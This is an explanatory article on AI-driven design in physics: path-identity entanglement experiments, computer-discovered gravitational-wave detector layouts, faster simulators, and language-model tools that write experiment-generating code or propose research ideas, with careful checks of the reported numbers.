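| 45° | 67.5° | 0.459 ± 0.064 | 0.707 |

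The four values add up to *S* = 2.27. Wang and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.08 and say the result exceeds 2 by more than three standard deviations. That uncertainty looks somewhat small. If the four errors in the table are independent, they combine to 0.11 (the square root of the sum of their squares), which makes the excess about two and a half standard deviations.

The team also has evidence of entanglement that does not depend on *S*. They measured the outer photons in many combinations of polarisation and reconstructed their state, a procedure called quantum state tomography. The state's fidelity with |HH⟩ + |VV⟩ was 0.868 ± 0.007, and no unentangled state can exceed 0.5. The concurrence, which runs from 0 for no entanglement to 1 for maximum entanglement, was 0.746 ± 0.013.

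The journal version appeared in Physical Review Letters on 6 December 2024. The fidelity is respectable for a first demonstration. According to *Photonic Entanglement for Fundamental Tests and Quantum Communication*, the first entanglement-swapping experiment, in 1998, produced entanglement too weak to violate a Bell inequality, and a later one did violate it. But the Nanjing experiment tested whether the new method works, and it gives no evidence that the method produces better entanglement than swapping does today.

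In the second part of the experiment, the researchers used the explanation to change the setup. If they stop detecting photon 3 and look only for one click each in paths 1, 2 and 4, the table shows that one unwanted case, P₂ with P₃, gets through. Its amplitude contains both ε₂ and ε₃, whereas each wanted amplitude contains only one of them. Weakening P₂ and P₃ therefore suppresses the unwanted case faster than the wanted ones, although the wanted events also become rarer.

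Wang and colleagues reduced these two amplitudes to about 0.18 of the other two and obtained a fidelity of 0.614 ± 0.011 and a concurrence of 0.265 ± 0.020. The photons were still entangled, as the theory predicted, but much less strongly. At a ratio of 0.18, the unwanted case should be about 3% as common as the wanted ones, or perhaps twice that, because two photons are more likely than one to trigger an imperfect detector. It therefore explains only a little of the decline. The rest may have come from extra photon pairs, which the formula leaves out.

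### The events that the experiment throws away

The state |HH⟩ + |VV⟩ describes only the events in which all four detectors click. Selecting events this way, known as post-selection, is common in quantum optics. With equal sources, the four discarded terms account for three quarters of the total probability in the output formula.

It also limits what one could do with the entanglement. A click in path 2 and another in path 3 do not guarantee that Alice and Bob have one photon each. The same two clicks occur when P₁ and P₃ fire, which sends both remaining photons to Alice, and when P₂ and P₄ fire, which sends both to Bob. With equal sources, these cases make up half of the events with both clicks. Alice and Bob can learn that they shared an entangled pair only by detecting their photons, which destroys them. Swapping has a similar problem when its pairs come from crystals like these, since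 one crystal may fire twice and the other not at all. Sources that delivered exactly one entangled pair on demand would solve the problem for swapping, but not for the four-source design, which depends on uncertainty about which sources fired.

Post-selection also makes it harder to use *S* as an argument against classical theories. *Experimental Bell inequality violation without the postselection loophole* (Lima, Vallone and Chiuri, 2009) discusses a well-known setup in which post-selection allows a classical model to reproduce the quantum predictions even with perfect detectors. The Nanjing setup is different, so that model does not automatically apply to it. Still, Wang and colleagues do not claim to have closed the usual loopholes, and it is safer to read their *S* as a sign of entanglement, assuming quantum mechanics, than as an independent test of quantum mechanics.

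In the paper's title, "independent" means that no single source could have supplied both Alice's and Bob's photons. But one laser drove all four sources in one crystal, and the method depends on a steady phase between them. A network between cities would have to keep that phase steady over the whole distance, which this experiment did not attempt.

Researchers had also entangled photons from separate sources by selecting events before. *Violation of Bell's Inequality with Photons from Independent Sources* did so with one photon from a crystal and one from a weakened laser beam, although these two met at a beamsplitter. *Colloquium* (2026) describes another method, based on interference between identical particles, that also does without shared entangled pairs and Bell-state measurements. A 2022 experiment using this method reached fidelities above 0.82, and Wang and colleagues cite it as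 related but distinct. The old belief about what entanglement requires was therefore already in some doubt when they did their test. Their more specific contribution was to show that path identity can create such entanglement.

A later experiment on overlapping photon sources has led to a published dispute. In *Violation of Bell Inequality with Unentangled Photons* (2025), a team that includes Krenn, Zeilinger and Xiao-Song Ma, who led the Nanjing work, claims a Bell violation without entanglement between the photons. *Unquestionable Bell theorem for interwoven frustrated down conversion processes* (2025) discusses additional assumptions behind that paper's inequality. It also cites a response by Wójcik whose title calls the nonlocality "apparent". The objection concerns what follows from a Bell-type inequality, so it does not affect the earlier experiment's fidelity of 0.868.

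### Larger designs

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues also asked PyTheus to entangle several pairs at once, and it found designs that need fewer ancillary photons than swapping, which gives the method more than theoretical interest. Swapping uses two ancillary photons per pair, so three pairs need six, but PyTheus found a design that needs four. It works because the station in the middle receives either three photons from Alice's side and one from Bob's, or one from Alice's side and three from Bob's, and the two possibilities are in superposition. For two pairs of three-level photons, another design needs six ancillary photons instead of eight.

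Arlt, Krenn and Gu (2025), in *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted*, take this further with designs for GHZ states of four, six and eight photons shared between two places. They also present designs for W states, which survive the loss of a photon better than GHZ states do, spread over as many as four places. Other designs entangle logical qubits, units of quantum information that are each encoded in several photons so that errors can be detected. The initial ideas came from AI-Mandel, a system of language-model agents that suggests research questions, screens them for novelty and feasibility, and uses PyTheus to look for designs. Arlt and colleagues then interpreted the results, checked how they worked and generalised them.

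These larger designs are proposals, and the only laboratory test of the scheme that Arlt and colleagues cite is the two-photon one from Nanjing. The larger designs will be much harder to build because more sources have to fire at once. The six-photon GHZ state, for example, needs four simultaneous pairs to supply its six photons and two ancillary ones. In the second part of the Nanjing experiment, the brighter sources each gave about 33,000 detected pairs a second from 80 million laser pulses. As a rough estimate, two given sources of that brightness would fire on the same pulse about 14 times a second, and four would do so about once every five days.

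## Urania: gravitational wave detectors that exist only in simulation

The gravitational wave detectors are far too large to build on an optical table, where physicists can at least attempt the larger PyTheus designs. According to Quanta Magazine, the project began after the first detection in 2015, when Rana Adhikari of Caltech wanted to know whether another layout could cover a broader band of frequencies. Adhikari had led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s. He turned to software that Krenn had first written for quantum optics, and with Yehonathan Drori they developed a new search program named Urania, after the Greek muse of astronomy. It has produced at least 50 layouts that outperform the best human plan in simulation, and everything known about their performance comes from calculation.

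### What LIGO measures and what limits it

A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in the direction at right angles. LIGO sends laser light down two perpendicular arms and compares the beams that return. It measures the strain,

*h* = Δ*L* / *L*,

where *L* is the length of an arm and Δ*L* is the difference in length that the wave causes between the two. A strain of 10⁻²¹, about the size of the first signal, changes 4 kilometres by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. That is roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

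When no wave passes, the returning beams nearly cancel at the output. A wave upsets the balance and lets a little light through. Physicists have added to this layout over several decades. Extra mirrors in each arm form a cavity that traps light for about 300 trips. Another mirror sends unused light back into the instrument, and one at the output makes the detector respond more strongly at some frequencies than at others. LIGO also uses squeezed light, in which one kind of quantum fluctuation is smaller than usual and another is larger. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's research group, estimates that people have explored only about ten fundamentally different topologies in 60 years.

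Ground vibration and heat in the mirror coatings limit what a detector can pick up, and so does the light itself. Photons arrive at random, which blurs the measurement (shot noise). They also kick the mirrors at random (radiation pressure noise). A brighter laser reduces the first effect and worsens the second. The kicks matter most at low frequencies, because a heavy mirror hardly responds to fast ones. In a simple interferometer, the best compromise between the two leaves a minimum noise power that physicists call the standard quantum limit:

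*S* ∝ ħ / (*m*ω²*L*²).

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, *m* is the mass of a mirror and ω is 2π times the frequency. Heavier mirrors and longer arms lower the limit. A detector can also get below the limit if its layout correlates the two kinds of noise so that they partly cancel. Physicists have known this since the early 1980s but have found it hard to exploit because there are so many possible layouts.

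### A grid that can imitate many detectors

Krenn and colleagues' template, the quasi-universal interferometer (UIFO), is a grid of beamsplitters and mirrors in which a fully transparent mirror counts as absent. A cell can also contain a Faraday isolator, which routes light differently depending on the direction it comes from. Lasers or sources of squeezed light feed the grid from three sides, and a detector sits on the fourth. The program adjusts reflectivities, laser powers, squeezing, mirror masses, phases and distances. A four-by-four grid has 310 parameters and a five-by-five grid has 463. With the right settings, the grid reproduces Voyager, the human plan used as the baseline.

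Tuning can remove a mirror, but it cannot turn a beamsplitter to face the other way or replace a laser with a detector. *ADAPT for Science* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that uses the three-by-three grid, describes each version of the grid with a string of 21 symbols. Nine interior cells have eight options each, and twelve edge positions have four each, which gives 8⁹ × 4¹², or about 2 × 10¹⁵, possible strings. Many are useless, such as those without a laser, but each of the others has its own set of parameters to tune.

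The simulator Finesse imitates a gravitational wave by lengthening all the horizontal stretches of the grid while shortening the vertical ones, then doing the reverse. It computes how strongly the output responds. The simulated noise consists of quantum fluctuations that enter through every open port and fluctuations in the laser's power and frequency, at the levels measured during LIGO's third observing run. Dividing the noise by the response gives the strain sensitivity, which is the noise expressed as a strain. A fourfold improvement means that this value is four times lower.

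Because more light reduces shot noise, a search without power limits would tend to turn up the lasers and add stronger resonances. Krenn and colleagues' list of limits allows 2 kilowatts to pass through an optical element and 3.5 megawatts to reflect from one. Their description of the loss puts the threshold for transmitted light at 5 kilowatts instead. A later paper on the same grid, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, gives an exact form for such a penalty:

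penalty = [α + β(*x* − *x*₀)] × σ(γ(*x* − *x*₀)).

In this formula *x* is the logarithm of the power on an element, *x*₀ is the logarithm of the limit, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With α = 10, β = 1 and γ = 1,000, the penalty is almost zero below the limit, jumps to about 10 at the limit, and then rises slowly. The jump outweighs a gain of at least four orders of magnitude in sensitivity. The slow rise gives a gradient method a slope to follow back to an allowed design.

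Urania starts from a pool of thousands of grids, with settings that are either random or taken from searches in other frequency bands. A thousand optimisers work in parallel. Each picks a grid from the pool, favouring good ones but sometimes taking a weaker one, which keeps the search from settling too early. The optimiser makes small random changes to the grid, then tunes all the parameters by a gradient method. If the result is better, it replaces the original. During the search, other processes remove parts that have no effect on sensitivity and add the simpler versions to the pool.

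Krenn and colleagues plot the loss of five of their best designs and find that it barely improved for long periods, then dropped suddenly. They interpret each drop as the discovery of a new strategy. The whole project took about 1.5 million CPU-hours, or some 170 years on a single processor core.

### How much better the designs are

Krenn and colleagues compared their best design in each band with both the original Voyager and the version retuned for that band.

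| Target | Band | Largest gain over original Voyager | Largest gain over retuned Voyager | Average gain over retuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 | 4.2 | not stated |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 | 2.2 | not stated |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

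In the supernova band, retuning Voyager made little difference to the largest gain, so most of that gain must come from the new layout. In the lowest band, most of the gain must come from retuning. If the optimiser missed much better settings for Voyager, the last two columns overstate what the new layouts add.

The averages matter more than the peaks for the number of events a detector would observe. A detector with four times less noise can pick up the same kind of source four times farther away. If sources are spread evenly through space, their number grows with the volume, which is the cube of the distance. For neutron star mergers, this gives

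4.1³ ≈ 69.

Krenn and colleagues give 68.7, presumably from an unrounded average. For the supernova band they give 3.8, while 1.6³ is about 4.1. Cubing the peak gains instead would give 149 for the first band and 64 for supernovae. The supernova figure would be about seventeen times too high, because the design achieves its factor of 4 only in part of the band. When they wrote, no observatory had detected either kind of signal, so even 69 times the expected rate might mean few detections.

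These numbers come from the preprint of December 2023. Physical Review X published the paper on 11 April 2025, according to *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*. Caltech Experimental Gravity's page, which cites the journal version, puts the increase in observable volume for neutron star mergers at about 50 times, which corresponds to an average gain of 3.7 in sensitivity. For black hole mergers with the all-purpose designs, it gives an increase of two to five times, depending on the design. Krenn and colleagues referred to artificial intelligence in the preprint but later described their method in a workshop abstract as "an intelligent computational strategy".

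The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, where Krenn led the work, was less precise in its announcement, *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*. It said the results could improve "the range of detectable signals by more than an order of magnitude". If "range" means distance, none of the gains in the table is that large. If it means volume, the statement is correct for the neutron star band but not for the supernova band.

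Adhikari gave Quanta Magazine a much smaller number. He said LIGO would have had "something like 10 or 15%" better sensitivity all along if the program's ideas had been available when the observatory was being built. His estimate concerns LIGO as it exists, whereas the factors in the table compare specialised designs with Voyager in particular bands, so the two are not directly comparable. By the same cube rule, a 10 to 15% improvement would let LIGO observe a volume 33 to 52% larger, a considerable gain for an existing observatory.

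### The three designs that people explained

The raw designs were unreadable. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that they looked like "alien things", with no sense of symmetry or beauty, and that he would have called one of them ridiculous if his students had proposed it. Automatic simplification removed most of the clutter. The researchers then shortened long cavities by hand, replaced some cavities with single mirrors that shift the phase of the light by the same amount, and tuned the remaining parts again. Quanta reports that it took months to understand what the design was doing.

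Krenn and colleagues present three designs in detail. All three, like most of the others they looked at, replace LIGO's central arrangement, in which a beamsplitter divides light from one laser between the arms. In Urania's version, light enters each arm separately from the side, and a beamsplitter at the corner of the L combines the light that comes out.

To see why this can work, suppose the light in one arm has amplitude *A* and the light in the other has amplitude −*A*. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which multiplies the amplitudes by (1 + iε) and (1 − iε), where ε is a tiny change of phase. The two arms then contain

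*A* + iε*A* and −*A* + iε*A*.

The bright laser light has opposite signs in the two arms, while the signal has the same sign in both, and the same is true at the beamsplitter's two outputs. If a mirror closes one output and reflects its light back, the laser light can cancel at the other output while the signals add up. The corner beamsplitter thus performs the function of two of LIGO's recycling mirrors, which leaves one fewer distance to control. The all-purpose design also needs only two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses a single 152-watt laser.

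When the researchers put Voyager's central arrangement into this design, they got the same optical response as with the new one. Krenn and colleagues liken the new arrangement to a scheme that Ronald Drever, a pioneer of these detectors, proposed in the early 1980s.

The all-purpose design gets most of its advantage from what happens to the signal afterwards. Fluctuations in the light's brightness push the mirrors, which changes the path length and therefore the light's phase, so brightness and phase become correlated. The signal then passes through a 3-kilometre filter cavity, which treats each frequency differently so that the detector can measure the combination of brightness and phase in which the two kinds of quantum noise largely cancel. Physicists had already proposed this technique, called variational readout. The program's version also sends a little light from the filter back into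 the interferometer. Light pressure then acts on the mirrors like a weak spring, which improves sensitivity at 30 hertz by a factor of 1.4 compared with a sealed filter. The filter may be the 3-kilometre ring that Quanta describes, which Adhikari's team traced to principles Russian physicists had identified decades earlier.

In the supernova design, light from the corner beamsplitter enters a ring containing a 17-metre cavity whose mirrors weigh only 10 grams, so the pressure of light moves them easily. Krenn and colleagues concluded that this movement amplifies the signal, and they tested the idea by making every mirror in the simulator infinitely heavy. The comparison showed that this radiation pressure amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding only a little quantum noise. They describe the arrangement as a new generalisation of the optical spring, which physicists had previously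 applied only to LIGO's standard layout.

Krenn and colleagues call the neutron star design the least intuitive of the three. One of its lasers enters through a recycling mirror at the end instead of through an arm. Like the supernova design, it amplifies the signal in a short cavity with 10-gram mirrors, and it adds a 100-metre filter cavity. To make the design simple enough to explain, the researchers gave up half its sensitivity. If that loss applies across the band, the simplified version has an average gain over the retuned Voyager of about 2, compared with 4.1 for the record-setting original, and increases the observable volume about 9 times instead of 69.

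The researchers published the collection as the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. The preprint usually gives a total of 50 designs, but its figures for the separate bands (7, 10, 3 and 39) add up to 59, as does a caption. Depending on the count, 47 or 56 designs lack a published explanation of the kind given for these three. The researchers looked at some of the others and recognised shared features, but the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light acknowledges that many of the tricks remain completely alien to them. The unexplained designs have been checked in much the same way as the three, since the same simulator computed the sensitivity of all of them.

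### What the checks caught

The narrow resonances placed exactly on the tested frequencies exploited the objective function, not a flaw in the simulator, since a resonance really does make a detector very sensitive at one frequency. With 100 test frequencies, this strategy no longer worked, probably because a grid of this size has too few cavities to produce a useful resonance at every one.

This makes the exploit harder but doesn't rule it out. If 100 points are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 20 to 5,000 hertz, as in Feng and colleagues' version of the task, neighbouring points are almost 6% apart. Around 1,000 hertz, that leaves gaps of nearly 60 hertz. A simple safeguard is to compute a finished design's sensitivity at frequencies between these points.

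A more serious problem came from the mirror coatings. Heat makes the atoms in a coating jiggle, which moves its surface slightly. The main search left out this thermal noise. When Krenn and colleagues calculated it for the simplified designs, they found it "unacceptably high" in those with short cavities and light mirrors. The program could make cavities as short as 10 centimetres, and its score did not penalise short ones.

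Short cavities have this problem because the spot of light on each mirror is small, so the jiggling averages out less. The researchers raised the minimum length to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. For mirrors of comparable stability, the width of the spot grows with the square root of the cavity's length, so a cavity 50 times longer has a spot about seven times wider and registers about one-seventh as much thermal movement from each mirror.

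More strongly curved mirrors can also enlarge the spot, but they bring the cavity closer to the point where it can no longer hold the light. The stability factor *g* approaches 1 or −1 as the cavity nears that point. Krenn and colleagues assumed values of 0.9 for the long arms, 0.99 for the 100-metre filter cavity and 0.999 for the short cavities. They justify the last value with an experiment that operated a short cavity at −0.999962. That experiment shows that such a cavity can work by itself, but not that one would work inside a kilometre-scale detector.

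Sources differ on how completely the new lengths solved the problem. Caltech Experimental Gravity states that the thermal noise of all three simplified designs is now comparable to Voyager's or lower, and that it stays below the designs' own quantum noise. In the preprint, Krenn and colleagues are less optimistic about the all-purpose design. Its advantage lies mainly at low frequencies, where thermal noise in the arms is the main obstacle, and they consider better coatings necessary to benefit fully from the design. They calculated that, even with thermal noise included, the detector could observe merging black holes at greater distances than Voyager could, mainly for black holes below about 70 solar masses.

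The group's page also differs from the preprint on which noise the search counted. According to the page, the score includes thermal noise but not laser noise, whereas in the preprint it includes laser noise and mostly leaves out thermal noise. The preprint's version fits better with the later correction, because a search that already counted thermal noise would be unlikely to choose cavities that later failed because of it. However, the published collection does contain some designs from searches that included thermal and seismic noise.

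The researchers also tested how well the designs tolerate errors. They changed one parameter at a time by 1% or 0.1%, then retuned everything an operator could easily adjust, such as laser power, squeezing and phases. This recovered most of the lost sensitivity. A few parameters need very careful manufacture, and Caltech Experimental Gravity gives an accuracy of about 0.1% for some beamsplitters' reflectivity. In a harsher test, the researchers changed all parameters at random by up to about 0.1% and retuned, repeating this 100 times for each design. Sensitivity dropped, but Krenn and colleagues judged the designs "not unreasonably sensitive" to such changes. Allowing retuning is fair because LIGO's operators also adjust their instrument after installation.

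### What would have to happen before anyone builds one

Krenn and colleagues regard most of the designs as possible upgrades to the existing LIGO sites because the designs don't require new vacuum tubes several kilometres long, but several problems remain.

The first is the pair of lasers, which must keep exactly opposite phases for the signal to add up and the bright light to cancel. The researchers admit that this may be hard with current technology. They suggest splitting the light of a single laser near the corner and steering it into both arms with extra mirrors. That would remove the need to synchronise two lasers, but it would make the layout close to a zero-area Sagnac interferometer, another known type.

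The designs would also be difficult to control. A cavity only resonates when the distance between its mirrors is right to within a tiny fraction of a wavelength, so a real detector needs a system that constantly corrects the position of every mirror. Urania searches for a good operating point but does not work out how to reach it or stay there. Two of the designs use 10-gram mirrors, which are harder to control because they respond so strongly to light. These mirrors are also hard to cool by letting them radiate heat, because they are small and exposed to very intense light. Krenn and colleagues point to newer ideas for cooling mirrors with light.

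Optical losses also need closer study. The search assumed that every element loses only 5 parts per million of its light, a rough estimate of what is achievable today. It also assumed that a beam keeps a single ideal shape throughout the instrument. Real beams do not fit perfectly from one cavity into the next, so some light is lost at each transition. Hot spots on the mirrors distort the beam further. Squeezed light is particularly vulnerable to loss, because any loss replaces part of it with ordinary fluctuations.

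Caltech Experimental Gravity lists other effects the search did not include: thermal motion of the wires that suspend the mirrors, ground vibration, changes in gravity as matter moves nearby, noise from the systems that align the mirrors, and instabilities in which light and mirror vibrations reinforce each other. Several of these are worst at low frequencies, where the all-purpose design has most of its advantage. The group acknowledges that including these effects might lead to different topologies.

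According to the group's page, nobody has built any of the discovered topologies. The page suggests that a small version of one of them in Caltech's 40-metre laboratory could test its key physics. Such a test could show, for example, whether the side-pumped arms can be controlled and whether the light mirrors amplify a signal as calculated. It would not show how the design performs with 4-kilometre arms.

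### Faster simulators and what they change

With no hardware to test, researchers have mostly worked on making the simulation faster. Finesse cannot calculate how the score changes with each parameter, so a search program has to change each parameter slightly in turn and run the simulation again. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues give an example with 169 parameters, where one run takes about 1.2 seconds. A single step of the search needs 170 runs, which take almost three and a half minutes.

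They therefore trained a neural network as a surrogate model. Their program, SPROUT, first trains the network on a million random designs, fewer than 5% of which respect the power limits. It then improves 200,000 designs using the network alone and saves five versions of each. Finesse checks these million new designs, and SPROUT retrains the network on the results. The cycle runs five times.

The check in Finesse is essential because the network is only an approximation, and the search will favour designs that the network overrates. In SPROUT, the errors found by this check become training data. But if the network underrates a good design, the search moves away from it, and the design may never be tested in Finesse. A design that exploits a gap in Finesse itself will still pass the check.

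On the largest grid tested, three by three, five days of direct search with Finesse reached a best strain sensitivity of 1.68 × 10⁻²¹. SPROUT reached 7.92 × 10⁻²⁴, about 200 times better, in roughly 26 hours of processing and with a fourteenth as many simulator runs. On the smallest grid, the direct search's result was better by a factor of nearly five. The direct search did far worse on the larger grids than on the smallest, although larger grids offer more freedom. It apparently ran out of time before using that freedom, so a poor result from such a search is only weak evidence that no good design exists.

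The gain so far is in speed rather than in the designs themselves. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues fixed the orientation of the beamsplitters and the position of the detector, and used only a few kinds of component. They write that these restrictions limit the search to rediscovering known detectors, and that finding better ones will require other components and topologies.

Another solution is to rewrite the simulator so that it calculates the effect of every parameter directly. Klimesch and Krenn (2025) did this in *A Differentiable Interferometer Simulator for the Computational Design of Gravitational Wave Detectors*, following Finesse closely. Their program includes quantum noise and the pressure of light on mirrors, and is available free on PyPI as *Differometor*. Running a design through both programs can reveal a coding error in one of them, but it is a weak test of the physics because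 both rest on much the same assumptions. The new simulator treats light as plane waves, for example, so it cannot show losses that occur when a beam's shape does not fit a cavity.

Kannan, Papalexakis and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations*, address beam shape with another surrogate, trained on Finesse simulations that included more complicated beam shapes and the finite size of the mirrors. They report that it runs 815 times faster than existing packages, but their timings show that this figure applies to the slower of two packages. The surrogate is about 160 times faster than Finesse. In a short trial optimisation it was only about three times faster, mainly because converting the model took time. Depending on the test, it was also about two to twelve times less accurate on a layout missing from its training data than on the most complex layout in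 that data. This is a serious weakness in a search for new topologies, because the layouts of interest will not be in the training data. Kannan and colleagues propose using the surrogate to discard poor candidates quickly, a task for which rough accuracy may be enough.

Optimisers with a fuller noise model still need human judgement. Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, built a differentiable copy of GWINC, a standard program for adding up a detector's noise sources, and used it on two imaginary detectors in Spain. Without a size limit, their optimiser made the arms longer. They also had to limit the size of the light spot on the mirrors by hand. In GWINC a larger spot always means less thermal noise, but real coatings have defects that limit how large the spot can be, and GWINC does not model them. Urania's search had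 used very small spots because its score ignored thermal noise, whereas an optimiser that counts thermal noise can choose spots too large for real mirrors. People also inspected the proposed sites and moved the detectors by up to 500 metres before the final tuning.

Feng and colleagues had two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, rewrite the search procedure. The models proposed changes to how the program picks and tunes starting designs, and a differentiable simulator tested every proposal. The resulting program, ADAPT, compares a new grid with 15,409 earlier designs, adapts the 64 closest ones and gradually narrows them down to one. It tunes designs with a variant of the common Adam algorithm that takes large steps early and small ones near the end.

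They tested it on eight grids that it had not encountered during development. The average loss was 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best conventional method, which they describe as a reduction of 54.9%. That percentage is hard to interpret because the loss is a logarithm. For a design within the power limits, it is the average of

log₁₀(noise of the design / noise of a reference detector).

ADAPT's average loss of 0.204 means 10^0.204 ≈ 1.6 times the reference noise, while the conventional method's 0.452 means about 2.8 times. ADAPT's designs were therefore about 43% less noisy. But even its best result, with a loss of 0.075, was on average about 19% noisier than the reference detector. ADAPT searched a given grid better than the conventional method but did not produce a new record detector.

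Most of the improvement seems to come from the choice of starting point. When Feng and colleagues kept that choice but tuned with ordinary Adam, the average loss rose only to 0.256. When they started from a single earlier design and let a language model improve the tuning method, the average loss was 0.423. They leave tests against real measurements to future work.

Faster programs could run some of Urania's later checks during the search. Krenn and colleagues suggest adding tolerance to small errors to the loss, and thermal noise could be added too, so that the program would avoid fragile designs and short cavities from the start. Explaining the results will not get faster in the same way. People took months to work through a few of Urania's designs, and a one-day search can add new ones much faster. In the talk *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2026),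 recorded in May, Jonathan Klimesch argued that researchers will need new tools to interpret such designs if they want to use them.

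## Language models that write a general rule instead of one design

In quantum optics too, researchers often needed days or weeks to work out a machine's solution, when they managed it at all, Krenn says in the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026). He and a team led by his doctoral student Sören Arlt have tried to shorten this work by having a language model write a short computer program instead of a single design. The program generates a series of experiments, one for each size of state in a family of quantum states. They call this approach meta-design and published it in Nature Machine Intelligence in early 2026.

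### A rule in place of a layout

PyTheus searches among graphs of photon sources and returns a design for one target. Anyone who has a design for six photons and wants one for eight must search again in a much larger space. With two polarisations, the number of perfect matchings in the full graph rises from 960 for six photons to about 43 million for twelve.

A family of states usually follows a pattern, so the experiments that produce it may follow one too. People already had such a rule for GHZ states, and the model found one again. In its simplest form, the rule reads like this:

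- Take an even number of photon paths and arrange them in a ring.
- Put a source of horizontal pairs between paths 1 and 2, another between 3 and 4, and so on.
- Put a source of vertical pairs in each of the remaining gaps, including the one between the last path and the first.

This rule can be written in a few lines of Python with a loop. For four paths, the code produces the square of four crystals that the group designed by hand after Melvin. It also produces the twelve sources for twelve paths without a search.

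Computing the states a program produces is easy, but finding a program that produces given states is hard. The team therefore generated programs automatically, computed their states, and trained the model to predict the program from the states. Gragera Garcés (2026), in *Meta-design*, puts the model's size at roughly 100 million parameters, which is small for a language model and limits how large an experiment it can handle. The researchers give the trained model the first three states of a family, for four, six and eight photons, and it returns Python code.

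### Larger sizes as the test

The model does not check its own programs, so the team ran each one, computed the state that the resulting setup would produce, and calculated that state's fidelity with the target. For four, six and eight photons, the fidelity shows whether the program produces the states the researchers asked for. The model never received the states for ten or more photons, so the fidelity there also shows whether the program continues the pattern.

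They tried 20 families:

| Result of the best program | Families |
|---|---|
| Correct at the three given sizes and at larger ones | 6 |
| Correct for four, six and eight photons, then wrong | 6 |
| Correct for four and six photons only | 4 |
| Correct for four photons only | 4 |

People already knew a rule for four of the six solved families, so those four served as a test with known answers. Arlt told Gragera Garcés that for one family people had already solved, the model found a rule that uses a completely different strategy.

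The rules for the other two solved families were new. One family describes a chain of tiny magnets in which no two neighbours point up. Such states occur in chains of atoms where an excited atom stops its neighbours from becoming excited, but nobody had known how to make the whole family with photons. If V means up and H means down, three photons allow HHH, HHV, HVH, VHH and VHV. The four-photon experiment must produce these five terms with equal amplitudes, while its remaining photon stays horizontal. The six-photon experiment needs 8 terms and the eight-photon one needs 13. A program that continues the pattern correctly must produce 21 terms at ten photons and 34 at twelve. The second new rule covers the Majumdar-Ghosh states, which come from another model of a magnetic chain and include terms with negative signs.

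Getting all of this right by luck is very unlikely, but the test is a little weaker than it looks because the results at ten and twelve photons helped to select the programs. For each family, the team compared several programs and kept the one that stayed exact up to the largest size, using the average fidelity up to twelve photons to break ties. The team also found that every program that was right at ten photons was right at the larger sizes they tried, which is more persuasive evidence.

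The six programs that went wrong after eight photons still met the goal the model was trained on. Three examples can fit more than one pattern. For example, 5, 8 and 13 are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, which makes the next number 21, but they are also 1² + 4, 2² + 4 and 3² + 4, which makes it 20. One of the six programs was for the Dyck states, a family based on correctly nested brackets. Above eight photons, its setups still produced valid quantum states, but some of the expected terms were missing. The team thinks that such programs may describe families nobody has studied, and that training on more than three examples would reduce the ambiguity.

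Nobody had built any of the new setups when Gragera Garcés wrote about them in April 2026. The fidelities come from the usual calculation for such graphs.

### What a reader can learn from the code

According to the University of Tübingen, researchers can see from the code which structures repeat and which constraints matter. This is an advantage over a list of weights. For example, a reader of the GHZ program sees at once that the sources alternate around a ring.

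The code contains no explanation of why this produces a GHZ state, but a person can supply one by extending the argument for the four-crystal experiment. If the photon in path 1 comes from the horizontal source between paths 1 and 2, then path 2 already has its photon, so path 3 must get its photon from the source it shares with path 4, and so on around the ring. All the photons are then horizontal. If path 1's photon instead comes from the vertical source on its other side, all the photons are vertical.

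This argument covers every even number of photons, including numbers too large to simulate, whereas a fidelity test covers only the sizes researchers have run. It also lets an expert predict the effect of a change: removing one horizontal source leaves only the vertical term and destroys the entanglement, and halving the amplitude of one source halves the amplitude of one term, whatever the size of the ring. For the two new families, the tests make it very likely that the rule holds, but nobody has yet found the corresponding argument.

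Readable code can also contain parts that do nothing. All the setups for the Dyck states had extra crystals that did not contribute to the output, and the team covered them up in its diagram. A reader who tried to explain every line would have looked for a purpose those crystals did not have.

The method also needs a family of related problems that increase in size. Photon experiments have an obvious next size, but there is no obvious larger version of a gravitational wave detector for 800 to 3,000 hertz. The team expects meta-design to extend to such detectors, microscopes and molecules, but researchers would first have to decide what counts as a larger version of each problem.

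### Ideas written by language models

AI-Mandel, the agent system behind some of the larger entanglement designs, writes in ordinary language as well as in code. In *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents*, Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025) describe a system in which one agent receives three random physics abstracts, information about PyTheus, and two concepts that another program has picked as a promising combination. The agent can search the literature before it proposes an idea. A second agent accepts or rejects the idea based on its novelty, a third does so based on its feasibility, and a fourth intervenes when the discussion becomes repetitive. If the second and third agents both accept the idea, another agent translates it into a configuration file that specifies what PyTheus should look for. All of these agents use the same language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, so the agents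 that evaluate an idea are likely to miss some of the same problems as the agent that proposed it.

The agents accepted 187 ideas. Of 804 attempts to implement them, 739 succeeded, and 184 ideas succeeded at least once. From those 184, the researchers selected the seven they considered most interesting. They developed two of the seven into papers, and a third contributed to one of those papers. Arlt and colleagues believe that many of the others could become papers or student projects, but they give no scores or independent ratings. The researchers' own judgement was therefore the strictest filter, since they selected only about 4% of the ideas that had passed the automatic checks.

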